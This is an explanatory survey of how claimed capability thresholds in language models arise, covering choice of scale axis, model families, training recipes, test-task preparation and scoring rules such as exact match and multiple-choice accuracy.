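# Capability thresholds in language models: finding a sharp performance gap between model tiers and testing whether it is real

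## What a claim of a capability threshold says

A capability threshold is a point on a measure of scale below which language models fail a task and above which they succeed. AI researchers often claim to have found one. For example, a team gives the same test to a dozen models, finds that the small ones do no better than guessing while the large ones do well, and reports that the skill begins at 10 billion parameters. That number may reflect a real property of large models, or it may result from the choice of models, the way the team marked the answers, or chance. The published scores can look much the same in each case.

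### Models, scale and scores

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Its parameters are the numbers set during training, and a model's size usually means how many it has. A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers consist of many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a gating function sends each token to a few of them. The number of parameters active for each token is therefore much smaller than the total. Mixtral-8x7B, one of the cases in *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), has 47 billion parameters in total and about 13 billion active per token.

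The two counts can lie much further apart than that. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) includes a full tally for a model with 23 expert layers. Each layer holds 128 experts of 9,977,856 parameters, from which the gate picks six, plus one shared expert of 19,955,712 that every token passes through. The experts as a whole, and the part of them that a single token uses, come to

$$(128 \times 9{,}977{,}856 + 19{,}955{,}712) \times 23 \approx 29.8 \text{ billion}$$

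$$(6 \times 9{,}977{,}856 + 19{,}955{,}712) \times 23 \approx 1.8 \text{ billion}$$

With the rest of the network added, the model has 31.75 billion parameters in total and 3.31 billion active ones, or 3.75 billion active if the count includes the table that turns input tokens into numbers. A study that divides models at 10 billion parameters could place this one on either side, depending on whether it uses the total or the active count.

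Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run. It depends on both the parameter count and the amount of training text. For example, DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters as its Gopher model but used a similar amount of compute (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*). OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest runs have probably now passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

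A further measure looks at what the model has learned instead of what went into it. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which the model practises predicting text, and the pretraining loss is its average error at that:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and *T* is the number of tokens. Better prediction means lower loss. The loss falls along a smooth curve as models and datasets grow, so sudden changes in what models can do surprised people. A study can order its models by any of these quantities, and the one it uses is its scale axis. The cut point is the value on that axis where the study divides failing models from succeeding ones.

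The other axis is a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks called items. The chance level is the score that guessing would earn, which is 25% on four-option multiple choice, 50% on yes-or-no questions, and close to zero when the model must write out a number. Deciding whether a model is at chance takes some judgement. On Word in Context, a yes-or-no benchmark about word meanings, GPT-3 once reached about 55% on the development items. Wei and colleagues counted that as a failure because the small advantage over chance vanished on the official test items and did not seem to come from scale.

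### The definition from 2022

The same paper supplied the definition that most later work uses. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extending the trend among the smaller models would not have predicted it. Performance stays "near-random until a certain critical threshold" of scale and then climbs well above random. The idea goes back to a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson on how large systems acquire properties that their parts do not have. According to Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues added unpredictability and the size of the jump to Anderson's idea. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the definition almost word for word and notes that researchers contest the suddenness.

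It contains four claims:

1. Models below the cut point score near chance.
2. Models above it score well above chance.
3. The change between them is abrupt: a step, and not a smooth trend that happens to be steep.
4. The scores of the smaller models gave no warning of it.

A study can establish the first two by comparing scores with the chance level. The third is about the shape of a curve in a region where the study may have no models, and the fourth depends on how one would have made the forecast.

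Three-digit addition is a standard example from the GPT-3 period. In a 2022 paper by Deep Ganguli and colleagues, as reported by Berti and colleagues, accuracy was 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion, and 80% at 175 billion. The smallest model is at chance and the largest is far above it, but the results include no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so they don't show whether the rise in between was sudden.

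The largest model's 80% may not even have been surprising. It looks like a leap because a straight line through the first two percentages, drawn against the logarithm of size, predicts about 32%. But percentages flatten out near zero, and the logarithm of the odds (right answers divided by wrong ones) does not. From 6 to 13 billion parameters, size grew 2.2-fold and the odds of a right answer 8.6-fold. From 13 to 175 billion, size grew 13.5-fold and the odds 46-fold. A forecaster who worked in odds and extended an S-shaped curve at its early pace would have predicted about 99%, more than the model scored. Three points, one of them as low as 1%, don't prove that the true curve was smooth, but they are consistent with a smooth curve.

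Wei and colleagues knew that the fourth claim was open to doubt. On six tasks where scores jumped suddenly, they also measured the probability the models gave to the correct answers, and found that it rose with size among small models whose scores had stayed flat. They could not use this to predict where the jump would come. They also warned that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, since better data or training methods might bring it to smaller models. Failure at every size tried so far is also weak evidence that larger models will fail. GPT-3's developers suspected that its basic design kept it at chance on Word in Context, but PaLM, a Google model of broadly similar design with 540 billion parameters and about eight times the compute, later scored above chance.

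### Three things that share the name

So far, "capability threshold" has meant a point on the scale axis. People also use "threshold" for a pass mark, the score that counts as success in a study, and for the level of difficulty at which a particular model breaks down. The three interact. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that the best AI systems of 2025 could complete software tasks that take a person about two and a half hours when the pass mark was a 50% success rate, but only tasks of 20 to 30 minutes when it was 80%.

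*A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) gives a clear example of breakdown by difficulty. Dai and Fan asked each of 205 models to count the identical items in a string, such as the letter *a* repeated with commas between, at every length in ascending order. They scored each reply as exactly right or wrong. They then looked for the length τ that best splits the record into two stretches, with the model right more than half the time in one and less than half the time in the other. They accepted a split only if two success rates fitted the record better than one, after a penalty for the extra complexity. The length τ of an accepted split is the model's counting capacity.

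The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% as the length increased by a tenth of the model's capacity. The exact capacity is less certain than the abruptness of this drop. One leading model counted to 89 when the items were separated by commas but only to 19 when they were separated by section signs, and a single scan of a model can differ from its other scans by 20 to 30%.

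A sharp limit within every model is compatible with limits that rise gradually from model to model, so it is not a threshold in scale. Capacity does rise with size (its correlation with total parameters is 0.69 among the 103 models whose sizes are public), but a benchmark with a fixed difficulty can make a gradual rise look like a threshold. Suppose counting capacity grew exactly as the square root of parameter count. If a test asked every model to count 100 items, scores would go from below 20% to above 80% as capacity passed from about 95 to 105, which requires only about a 22% increase in size. On a chart with models at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, that would look like a sudden jump. A test with lengths spread evenly from 1 to 600 would show the same models improving steadily.

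The phrase has another meaning in company safety policies. In Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2026), a capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards.

### What else could produce the gap

The addition scores rise from 8% at 13 billion parameters to 80% at 175 billion. The gap could be a real step, meaning that models become able to add somewhere between those sizes. David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, whose 2025 proposal Berti and colleagues adopt, would not call this emergence without evidence of a compact mechanism inside the network that explains the new behaviour. A curve of scores cannot provide that evidence. Requiring it is reasonable for a claim about how a network works, but less evidence is enough to claim that performance jumps.

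The gap could also be between two points on a steep but smooth trend, which the odds calculation allows. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 analysis by Sun and Wang that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks, six covering 1,186 models and six covering 4,569. Pooling so many different models could blur a step that exists within one family, so the result is stronger evidence against sharp thresholds in models generally than against a step in a particular series.

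Scoring may also explain an apparent threshold. If a sum earns credit only when every digit is right, steady progress on single digits can look like a late jump.

Sampling noise cannot explain a difference of 72 points, but it can explain many smaller ones. On a benchmark of 50 items, scores of 26% and 32% differ by only three correct answers.

Models on either side of a cut point often differ in more than size, so the gap between them may come from the training recipe (the data, the architecture, the later tuning). On a benchmark of simple arithmetic, Wei and colleagues found that GPT-3 models rose above chance at 13 billion parameters and Google's LaMDA models only at 68 billion. They also list 14 tasks on which LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion stayed near chance, while a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters and less training compute rose above it. They suspected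 that PaLM benefited from better data, with more code and more languages in it, and from a different way of splitting up numbers. Testing each difference separately would have cost too much.

The last possibility is random variation between training runs. Developers usually train a large model once, from a random starting point, but *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that the same model trained from another starting point may acquire a skill earlier or later.

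Several of these claims can be true together. If each training run near some model size either acquires the skill or doesn't, and the share of runs that acquire it grows steadily with size, then performance can jump between individual models while the average over many runs rises smoothly.

### Why it matters for dangerous abilities

Practical interest in capability thresholds comes largely from abilities that people want to predict, such as helping with weapons or breaking into computer systems. Bengio and colleagues write that specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably even while overall performance improves steadily, and that this hampers planning because nobody can say when a system will acquire a strategically important ability. They also note that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these leaps are, and that it is not yet clear whether newer forecasting methods will help.

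Their example is the addition of large numbers, at which models improved sharply once people prompted them to work step by step. The jump followed a change in the instructions and was not caused by model size. Their glossary also defines emergent capabilities by surprise, as abilities that arise unexpectedly in training and are hard to predict even with full knowledge of the set-up. That is the fourth claim of the 2022 definition, and it can be true even when the third is not.

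The two claims raise different problems for someone who has to prepare safeguards. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a dangerous skill that appears without warning is far harder to contain than one that develops along a predictable path. It also suggests that if certain skills reliably appear at certain values of the pretraining loss, developers could watch the loss during training and have their tests ready, even for a skill that appears abruptly.

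Anthropic relied on capabilities improving smoothly in a risk judgment it published in October 2024. The first version of its policy had mentioned a sixfold scaling buffer, a safety margin between the models it tested and the scale at which danger might begin. The company admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that margin, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. It judged the risk minimal at the time because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. If the margin refers to training compute, it would last only about thirteen months at the growth rate Bengio and colleagues estimate for the largest models, about fivefold a year. Tests during those months would show the ability growing if the trend were smooth, but if the ability appeared in a sudden step,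 they could show nothing until a model already had it.

Wei and colleagues note that risks that grow with scale deserve attention whether or not they meet the definition of emergence. A size threshold that is due to the training recipe can also make smaller models seem safer than they are. If those 14 tasks had been dangerous, a rule covering only models with at least 175 billion parameters would have missed the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model, which could do them.

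## Choosing the models and the measure of scale

A study can find a capability threshold only between two of the models it tests, and it reports the threshold in its chosen unit of scale, so the choice of models and the choice of unit can both change the result. *CypherMAS* (2026), a benchmark in which networks of AI agents must pass messages to one another, covers eleven models and puts the threshold at 27 billion parameters. Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters succeeded less than 10% of the time on most network layouts, while a Gemma model with 31 billion succeeded more than 85% of the time on all four. But OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which have about 20 and 120 billion parameters, almost never succeeded, so the benchmark would have shown no threshold if all its large models had come from that family. The gpt-oss models could not send several messages in one turn, so an agent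 that received two requests dealt with one and dropped the other, and the network stalled.

### What each measure leaves out

The total parameter count is easy to obtain for open models, but it does not reflect how much text a model was trained on or how much of the network processes each token. The active parameter count reflects the second of these but leaves out whatever the model has stored in the experts that a given token does not use. The two counts can also rank the same pair of models in opposite orders. *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (2026) puts a threshold near 3 billion active parameters, although a model with 2 billion active and 5 billion total parameters passed and a dense model with 3 billion failed.

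Training compute takes the amount of text into account. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, estimate it with a common approximation, in which *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

They note that Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters closely matches Llama 2 with 70 billion, and that the two were trained with similar compute. By the formula, the smaller model must have been trained on almost nine times as much text. A study of the Llama 2 family might therefore report a threshold at 70 billion parameters that a study of Llama 3 would put at 8 billion or lower, while a chart of compute would show the two models close together. Even compute doesn't account for the quality of the data or any changes developers make to a model after pretraining.

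### A threshold in pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures what that compute achieved. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) makes the best-known case for using it as the scale axis. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and tested a saved copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens. They also did 28 smaller training runs from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion tokens. All the models shared one architecture, one tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and one mixture of English and Chinese text.

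The tests were six English and six Chinese datasets, covering trivia, everyday inference, reading comprehension, pronoun resolution, examinations and mathematical word problems. On eight of the twelve, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the examination sets MMLU and C-Eval, and on the word problems of GSM8K and its Chinese translation, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. At a loss of 2.2, the model gives the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 11% (*e*<sup>−2.2</sup> ≈ 0.11).

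Plotted against loss, the points for all three large models fell on one curve. Plotted against compute, on most tasks they did not. Size seemed to matter only through its effect on loss, and Du and colleagues show how a size threshold would follow. With the amount of text held fixed, loss falls with size as

$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where *L*<sub>∞</sub> is the loss that no increase in size can remove, and *N*<sub>0</sub> and *α* are constants. If an ability appears once the loss drops below a value *η*, it appears at the size

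$$N = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

More training text lowers the loss at every size, so it also lowers this threshold. In the experiment, models with 6 billion parameters stayed near chance on the four hard tests after 250 billion tokens or fewer, but the one trained on 3 trillion scored above chance. On a chart of parameter counts, models with 6 billion parameters would therefore fall on both sides of the threshold.

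Scores climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2, so the tipping point is a bend in the curve rather than a step. The bend persisted when Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with continuous scores. It supports the claim that scores at higher losses don't predict the improvement that follows, but not the claim that performance jumps.

The figure of 2.2 also applies only to models with that tokenizer and that mixture of text. If another tokenizer cut the same text into 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the whole text equally well would have a loss of 2.2 / 0.9 ≈ 2.4 per token. Du and colleagues suggest measuring every model on one public text and correcting for vocabulary. In two other families, LLaMA and Pythia, they mostly found single curves relating loss to scores, but neither family had the data needed to test for the tipping point.

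Later work found abilities that pretraining loss does not track. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which Llama 2 models continued pretraining on text without English. Within 2,000 steps, they almost completely lost the ability to learn from examples in the prompt, while models with some English in the mix kept over 94% of it. This difference did not show in the loss curve. Pretraining loss is a good measure of scale for models trained with the same recipe, but it is unreliable for comparing models trained with different recipes.

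### Size against recipe: the binding study

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, compared many recipes on one narrow skill, remembering which value belongs to which name. The model reads a list of *K* pairs, then some filler text, then a question about one of the names. Its answer is whichever of the 25 possible values it considers most probable, so chance is 4%. If *p*(*K*) is the share of correct answers with *K* pairs, a model's capacity is the smallest number of pairs at which recall has dropped more than halfway to chance:

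$$k^* = \min\left\{K : p(K) < \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(p(1) + 0.04\big)\right\}$$

They ran this on 30 open models from ten families, with up to 12 billion parameters. They then excluded the smallest Pythia model, which got only 7% right with a single pair, because halfway between 7% and 4% is lost in noise. Removing that one model shrank the range of capacities from twelvefold to eightfold. The two families with the clearest range of sizes behaved quite differently:

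| Family | Parameters | Capacity (pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 410 million | 3 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 4 |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 6 |
| Pythia | 6.9 billion | 4 |
| Pythia | 12 billion | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 24 (the most the test can register) |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 16 |

With a pass mark of 10 pairs, Qwen2.5 has a threshold between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and Pythia has none across a 29-fold range of sizes. Qwen2.5's 7-billion model scores lower than its 3-billion model, so with a pass mark of 20, only its 3-billion model would pass.

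Ravulapalli and Chadha then sorted the models by recipe. Those with recipes from before 2023 had a median capacity of 3, and the modern ones had a median of 16. The groups overlap, since OPT-6.7B, an old model, reached the maximum of 24, while the modern OLMoE reached only 6. "Recipe" covers the data, tokenizer, architecture and optimizer together, so the comparison cannot show which of them matters. The comparison also doesn't hold size constant. Eight of the twelve modern models are dense models with about 7 billion parameters, and only three of the seventeen old ones are that large.

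A second measurement suggests that size explains part of the gap. For twelve models with at most 3 billion parameters, the researchers measured recall at much more closely spaced loads and estimated *K*<sub>50</sub>, the load at which recall falls halfway. *K*<sub>50</sub> grew as the 0.82 power of the parameter count, so a tenfold larger model holds about 6.6 times as many pairs. A regression that controlled for size detected no effect of recipe, but it used eleven models from four families, and only three of the models were modern, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The results also conflict less than they seem to, because Pythia's capacity rises up to 2.8 billion parameters and its plateau depends on the two largest models, which the second measurement left out.

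Filler also affects the gap between models. With eight pairs and no filler, recall in eight of the models ranged from 27% to 96%. After 256 tokens of filler, all eight scored between 10% and 31%, so a study that used only this version would have found little difference between them.

### Why sibling models are not independent evidence

Ravulapalli and Chadha report two p-values for the difference between old and modern recipes. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the recipe had no effect. The p-value is 0.00048 when every model is treated as an independent case, and 25 times as large, 0.012, when each family is treated as one case.

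The number of model families is a better guide to the sample size than the number of models, because models in a family share most of what might explain their scores. Four of the twelve modern models are a single OLMo-2 model at successive stages of tuning. All four have a capacity of 16, and they are closer to one observation than four. Pythia and OLMo each supply six of the 30 models.

There are about 52 million ways to choose which 12 of 29 models to call modern, but only 210 ways to choose 4 of 10 families. A two-sided test that shuffles the labels among whole families therefore can't give a p-value below 2/210, or about 0.0095, even if every modern family beats every old one. A p-value of 0.012 is close to the lowest this test can give.

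A standard approximation gives the number of independent cases that *n* related ones are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here *m* is the average number of models in a family and *ρ* is the correlation between siblings' scores. With 29 models in ten families, the sample is equivalent to about 15 independent models if the correlation is 0.5, and to ten if it is 1. Even ten may be too high, since three of the old families (Pythia, GPT-Neo and Cerebras-GPT) were trained on the same collection of text, the Pile.

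The same problem affects claims about thresholds. If all the models above a cut point belong to two families, the evidence that large models succeed comes from only two recipes, however many models there are. Comparing models of different sizes within a family is still the best way to isolate the effect of size, because the recipe stays much the same.

### Giving every model the same preparation

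Many developers now mix instructions and question-and-answer data into pretraining, or choose their data by how well it improves benchmark results. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this training on the test task, and it has an especially large effect on benchmark scores. The model need never see the test questions, so this isn't cheating, but it prepares some models for the test better than others.

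They tested 56 base models (models without later tuning), with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K, and fitted the accuracy *A* to

$$A = r + \alpha \max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta R$$

where *r* is the chance level, *C* is training compute and *c<sub>e</sub>* is the point on the log scale at which scores leave chance. *R* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the advantage of newer models at equal compute. It came to about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, with standard errors that treat each family as a group.

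Then they gave every model the same extra training before the test. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. The advantage of the newer models almost disappeared. When the team compared older models that had received the extra training with older models that hadn't, they found a similar gap, which supports the explanation.

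The extra training also lowered the threshold by a factor of 17. Before it, the older models' MMLU scores rose above chance at about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the scale of the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. After 64,000 practice examples, they rose above chance at about 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, the scale of the Pythia model with 410 million parameters. A straight line against the logarithm of compute now explained 95% of the variation in scores, up from 63%, and the trend above the new threshold was smooth.

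The smaller models seem to have scored low on MMLU largely because they lacked skill with the multiple-choice format. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared the probabilities that models assigned to the full text of each answer, instead of asking for a letter, newer models had no significant advantage. But format is probably not the only cause. Du and colleagues used a similar multiple-choice format in their reading-comprehension test, and scores on it improved from the start. They suspect that MMLU scores stayed flat for longer because the questions are harder.

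The 600,000 mathematics problems may also teach the skill instead of revealing it. Ravulapalli and Chadha found that a network with 5 million parameters could learn to hold about four pairs when trained only on the binding task. Whether to equalise the preparation depends on what the threshold is for. The unadjusted score suits someone choosing a model to use as it comes, but someone worried about a dangerous ability needs the lower threshold, because it reflects what a model could do after modest extra training.

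Many tasks have no large set of practice questions. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) addresses this by using a single worked sample, followed by reinforcement learning on the benchmark's own questions. Afterwards, model rankings were more consistent across two related mathematics benchmarks.

### How much the same compute can buy

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, measured how far models with equal compute differ. They collected scores for about 5,000 models from public leaderboards and tested some 2,400 more, most of them tuned after pretraining. For each level of pretraining compute they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed, which they call the attainable accuracy. An S-shaped curve described it well:

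$$q(z) = y_0 + \frac{h}{1 + e^{-(a + bz)}}, \qquad z = \log_{10} C$$

Here *y*<sub>0</sub> is the floor of the curve, *h* is its height, and *a* and *b* set its position and steepness. At 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the attainable accuracy was 83% on IFEval (a test of following precise instructions), 56% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and 54% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark.

Most models score below this boundary, some far below. Among base models, those with more compute sometimes scored lower than those with less. A study with one model at each level of compute can therefore find a false threshold if its smaller models happen to be weak for their compute and its larger ones strong, or miss a real threshold if the reverse is true.

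The boundary also moves over time on some tasks. Zhang and colleagues fitted it to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. Its coverage stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended level on four of the six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro. On MATH, newer models kept exceeding the boundary.

The boundary moved much more when measured by parameters. Between the earliest and latest models in the data, which run from 2022 to 2026, the attainable accuracy for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose at this size even though the benchmark's boundary in compute was stable, probably because developers now train small models on far more text and therefore use more compute. By the formula above, training a model with 13 billion parameters takes about 8 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP on 1 trillion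 tokens and about 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP on 15 trillion.

### Parameter thresholds go out of date

Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* that an ability they called moral self-correction emerges at 22 billion parameters. A model has this ability if asking it to avoid bias makes its answers less biased. The design was good for isolating size because it used eight models, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, all tuned on the same human feedback.

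The evidence for a threshold at 22 billion parameters varied between the three tests. On BBQ, a set of questions designed to elicit stereotyped answers, models below that size showed almost no bias to correct. On a test about admitting students to a law-school class, the change came at 52 billion. The evidence was clearest on a test of pronouns and occupations, where bias without the instruction was similar at every size, and the instruction reduced it only in models with 22 billion parameters or more.

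By October 2024 the figure had fallen to 3.8 billion. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024) tested seven models with 355 million to 70 billion parameters in *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, and found that every model with at least 3.8 billion improved when told to avoid bias. The smallest of these, Microsoft's Phi-3, beat every Llama 2 model on BBQ, including the 70-billion one. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Phi-3's safety training.

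Liu and colleagues' threshold, like the earlier one, depends on which models were tested. It is the size of Phi-3, and the next smaller model, with 1 billion parameters, came from a different developer with a different recipe. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no open family covered the whole range with one recipe. They also counted correct answers on BBQ, where Ganguli and colleagues had used a bias score, so the two thresholds don't measure quite the same thing. Still, the result shows that 22 billion parameters was not a minimum.

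*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) describes the general trend: better data, algorithms and architectures keep raising what a model can do per parameter. On reasoning benchmarks, according to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), this ratio doubles about every 3.5 months. If a threshold follows that trend, its size after *t* months is

$$N(t) = N(0) \times 2^{-t/3.5}$$

and a threshold at 10 billion parameters falls to about 0.9 billion within a year.

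The doubling does not seem to apply to factual knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also compares 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 on questions of fact. If the doubling applied, accuracy at a given size should have risen by about 15 percentage points a year, but there was no detectable rise. A parameter threshold for recalling obscure facts may therefore hold for years, while a threshold for reasoning needs to be reported with a date.

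## How the scoring rule can create or hide a jump

The way a study scores answers can produce a threshold even when the models and scale axis are well chosen. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that this explains many of the reported jumps. They took outputs that showed a jump under one scoring rule, scored them under another, and got a smooth curve.

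### From smooth loss to a sudden score

The argument starts with the smooth fall of the loss. Suppose the average loss on each token of the answer falls as a power of the parameter count *N*, where *c* and *a* are positive constants:

$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{c}{N}\right)^{a}$$

The probability of the correct token is then

$$p(N) = e^{-\ell(N)}$$

and it rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose the answer is *L* tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right, a rule called exact match. If errors on different tokens are independent, the expected score is

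$$\text{exact match} \approx p^{L} = \exp\!\left(-L\left(\frac{c}{N}\right)^{a}\right)$$

The alternative that Schaeffer and colleagues used is token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the right one. Leaving insertions and deletions aside, its expected value is *L*(1 − *p*), which is a straight line in *p*. For a ten-token answer, the two rules give:

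| Probability of each correct token | Exact match | Edit distance (tokens wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.006 | 4 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

Raising *p* from 0.6 to 0.7 adds about 2 percentage points to exact match, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds 25. On a 50-item test, a model with *p* = 0.6 would score zero about three times in four.

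According to the formula, making the answer ten times as long has exactly the same effect on accuracy as multiplying *c* by 10<sup>1/*a*</sup>. On a logarithmic size axis, this moves the whole curve to the right without making it any steeper. If loss halves with every tenfold increase in size, a model must be about 2,100 times larger to do as well on ten-token answers as on one-token answers. The ability looks more sudden on the longer task because the sizes tested now include the curve's long flat start. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) derives a similar delay for any answer with several parts, such as a form whose fields must all be correct.

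Errors are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. If mistakes cluster in the same answers, exact match is higher than *p<sup>L</sup>*. In the extreme case, where one wrong token means all are wrong, exact match equals *p* and the effect disappears.

The three-digit addition scores from the GPT-3 period fit the formula well. The formula implies that the negative logarithm of accuracy falls as a power of model size. For accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80%, that quantity is 4.6, 2.5 and 0.22. Extending the decline between the first two models predicts an accuracy of 72% for the third (or between 63% and 81% if the 1% is rounded). This is closer to the actual score than the predictions from the straight line and the S-shaped curve, so the jump is roughly what a smoothly falling loss would produce.

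### The tests on GPT-3, BIG-bench and image networks

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on the four GPT-3 models then open to the public, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. On answers of four or five digits, scores jumped with model size under exact match but improved smoothly when the same outputs were scored by edit distance. Exact match also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as *p<sup>L</sup>* predicts, and on a larger set of sums even the smallest model scored above chance. But they tested no model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap, so the smooth curves are guesses about the region where the jump was supposed to be.

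Other developers kept their models private, so the team reanalysed those models' published scores on BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Possible jumps appeared under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 metrics. The jumps that Jason Wei had labelled by hand appeared under 4 metrics, and two of these, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for over 92% of the labelled jumps. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use those two metrics. However, BIG-bench often scores a task in several ways, and the other metrics rarely showed a jump.

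For the LaMDA models, whose outputs were available, the jumps disappeared when the team replaced multiple-choice accuracy with the Brier score. This score is the squared difference between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the correct answer (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), so lower is better.

Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps on purpose. In small networks that compress and reconstruct photographs, errors shrank steadily as network size increased, but the share of photographs with an error below a fixed cutoff rose abruptly. This shows that a scoring rule can create a jump on its own, though not that scoring created every reported jump. They say they are not ruling out emergent abilities in language models.

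### Multiple choice depends on the wrong answers too

The *p<sup>L</sup>* argument doesn't cover multiple choice, where the answer may be a single letter. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced what happens there. A model spreads its probability over its whole vocabulary, and the scorer keeps only the part that falls on the listed options. The right option's share is

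$$q = \frac{p_{\text{right}}}{\sum_i p_{\text{option } i}}$$

and the model scores 1 if the right option has the largest share and 0 otherwise. If the right option out of four has a probability of 0.4 and the other three split the remaining 0.6 evenly, the model is correct. If one wrong option gets all 0.6, it is wrong.

A smooth rise in probability can produce a jump in the score. Suppose a small model gives the right option on a two-option question a probability of 0.02 and the wrong one 0.03. A medium model gives them 0.10 and 0.11, and a large one 0.30 and 0.25. The right option's probability rises fifteenfold, but its share of the two options' combined probability rises only from 40% to 48% to 55%. The score is 0 for the small and medium models and 1 for the large one, because only the large model gives the right option the higher probability. A whole benchmark will jump this way only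 if many of its questions change from wrong to right at about the same scale.

The team measured how much predictability is lost at each stage of scoring. Using five model families and twelve benchmarks, they calculated how closely the score on each question tracked training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they restricted the probabilities to the listed options, that share fell to about 40%. Converting these restricted probabilities to Brier scores changed little, and converting them to accuracy lowered the correlations further.

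The Brier score had removed LaMDA's jumps, but it did not restore predictability. Predictability is lost at an earlier step, when the wrong options enter the calculation. For a given probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong options can vary by several orders of magnitude. Averaging over questions doesn't cancel this variation, because moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the score only if one of them was competing with the right answer.

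### Continuous scores that improve without the skill

The Brier score can also hide a jump. Du and colleagues checked their tipping point, a pretraining loss of about 2.2, by rescoring MMLU and C-Eval with the probability of the correct choice and with the Brier score. The probability of the correct choice stayed at the guessing level until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose. The Brier score began to improve earlier, but Du and colleagues argue that this early improvement was not progress on the task.

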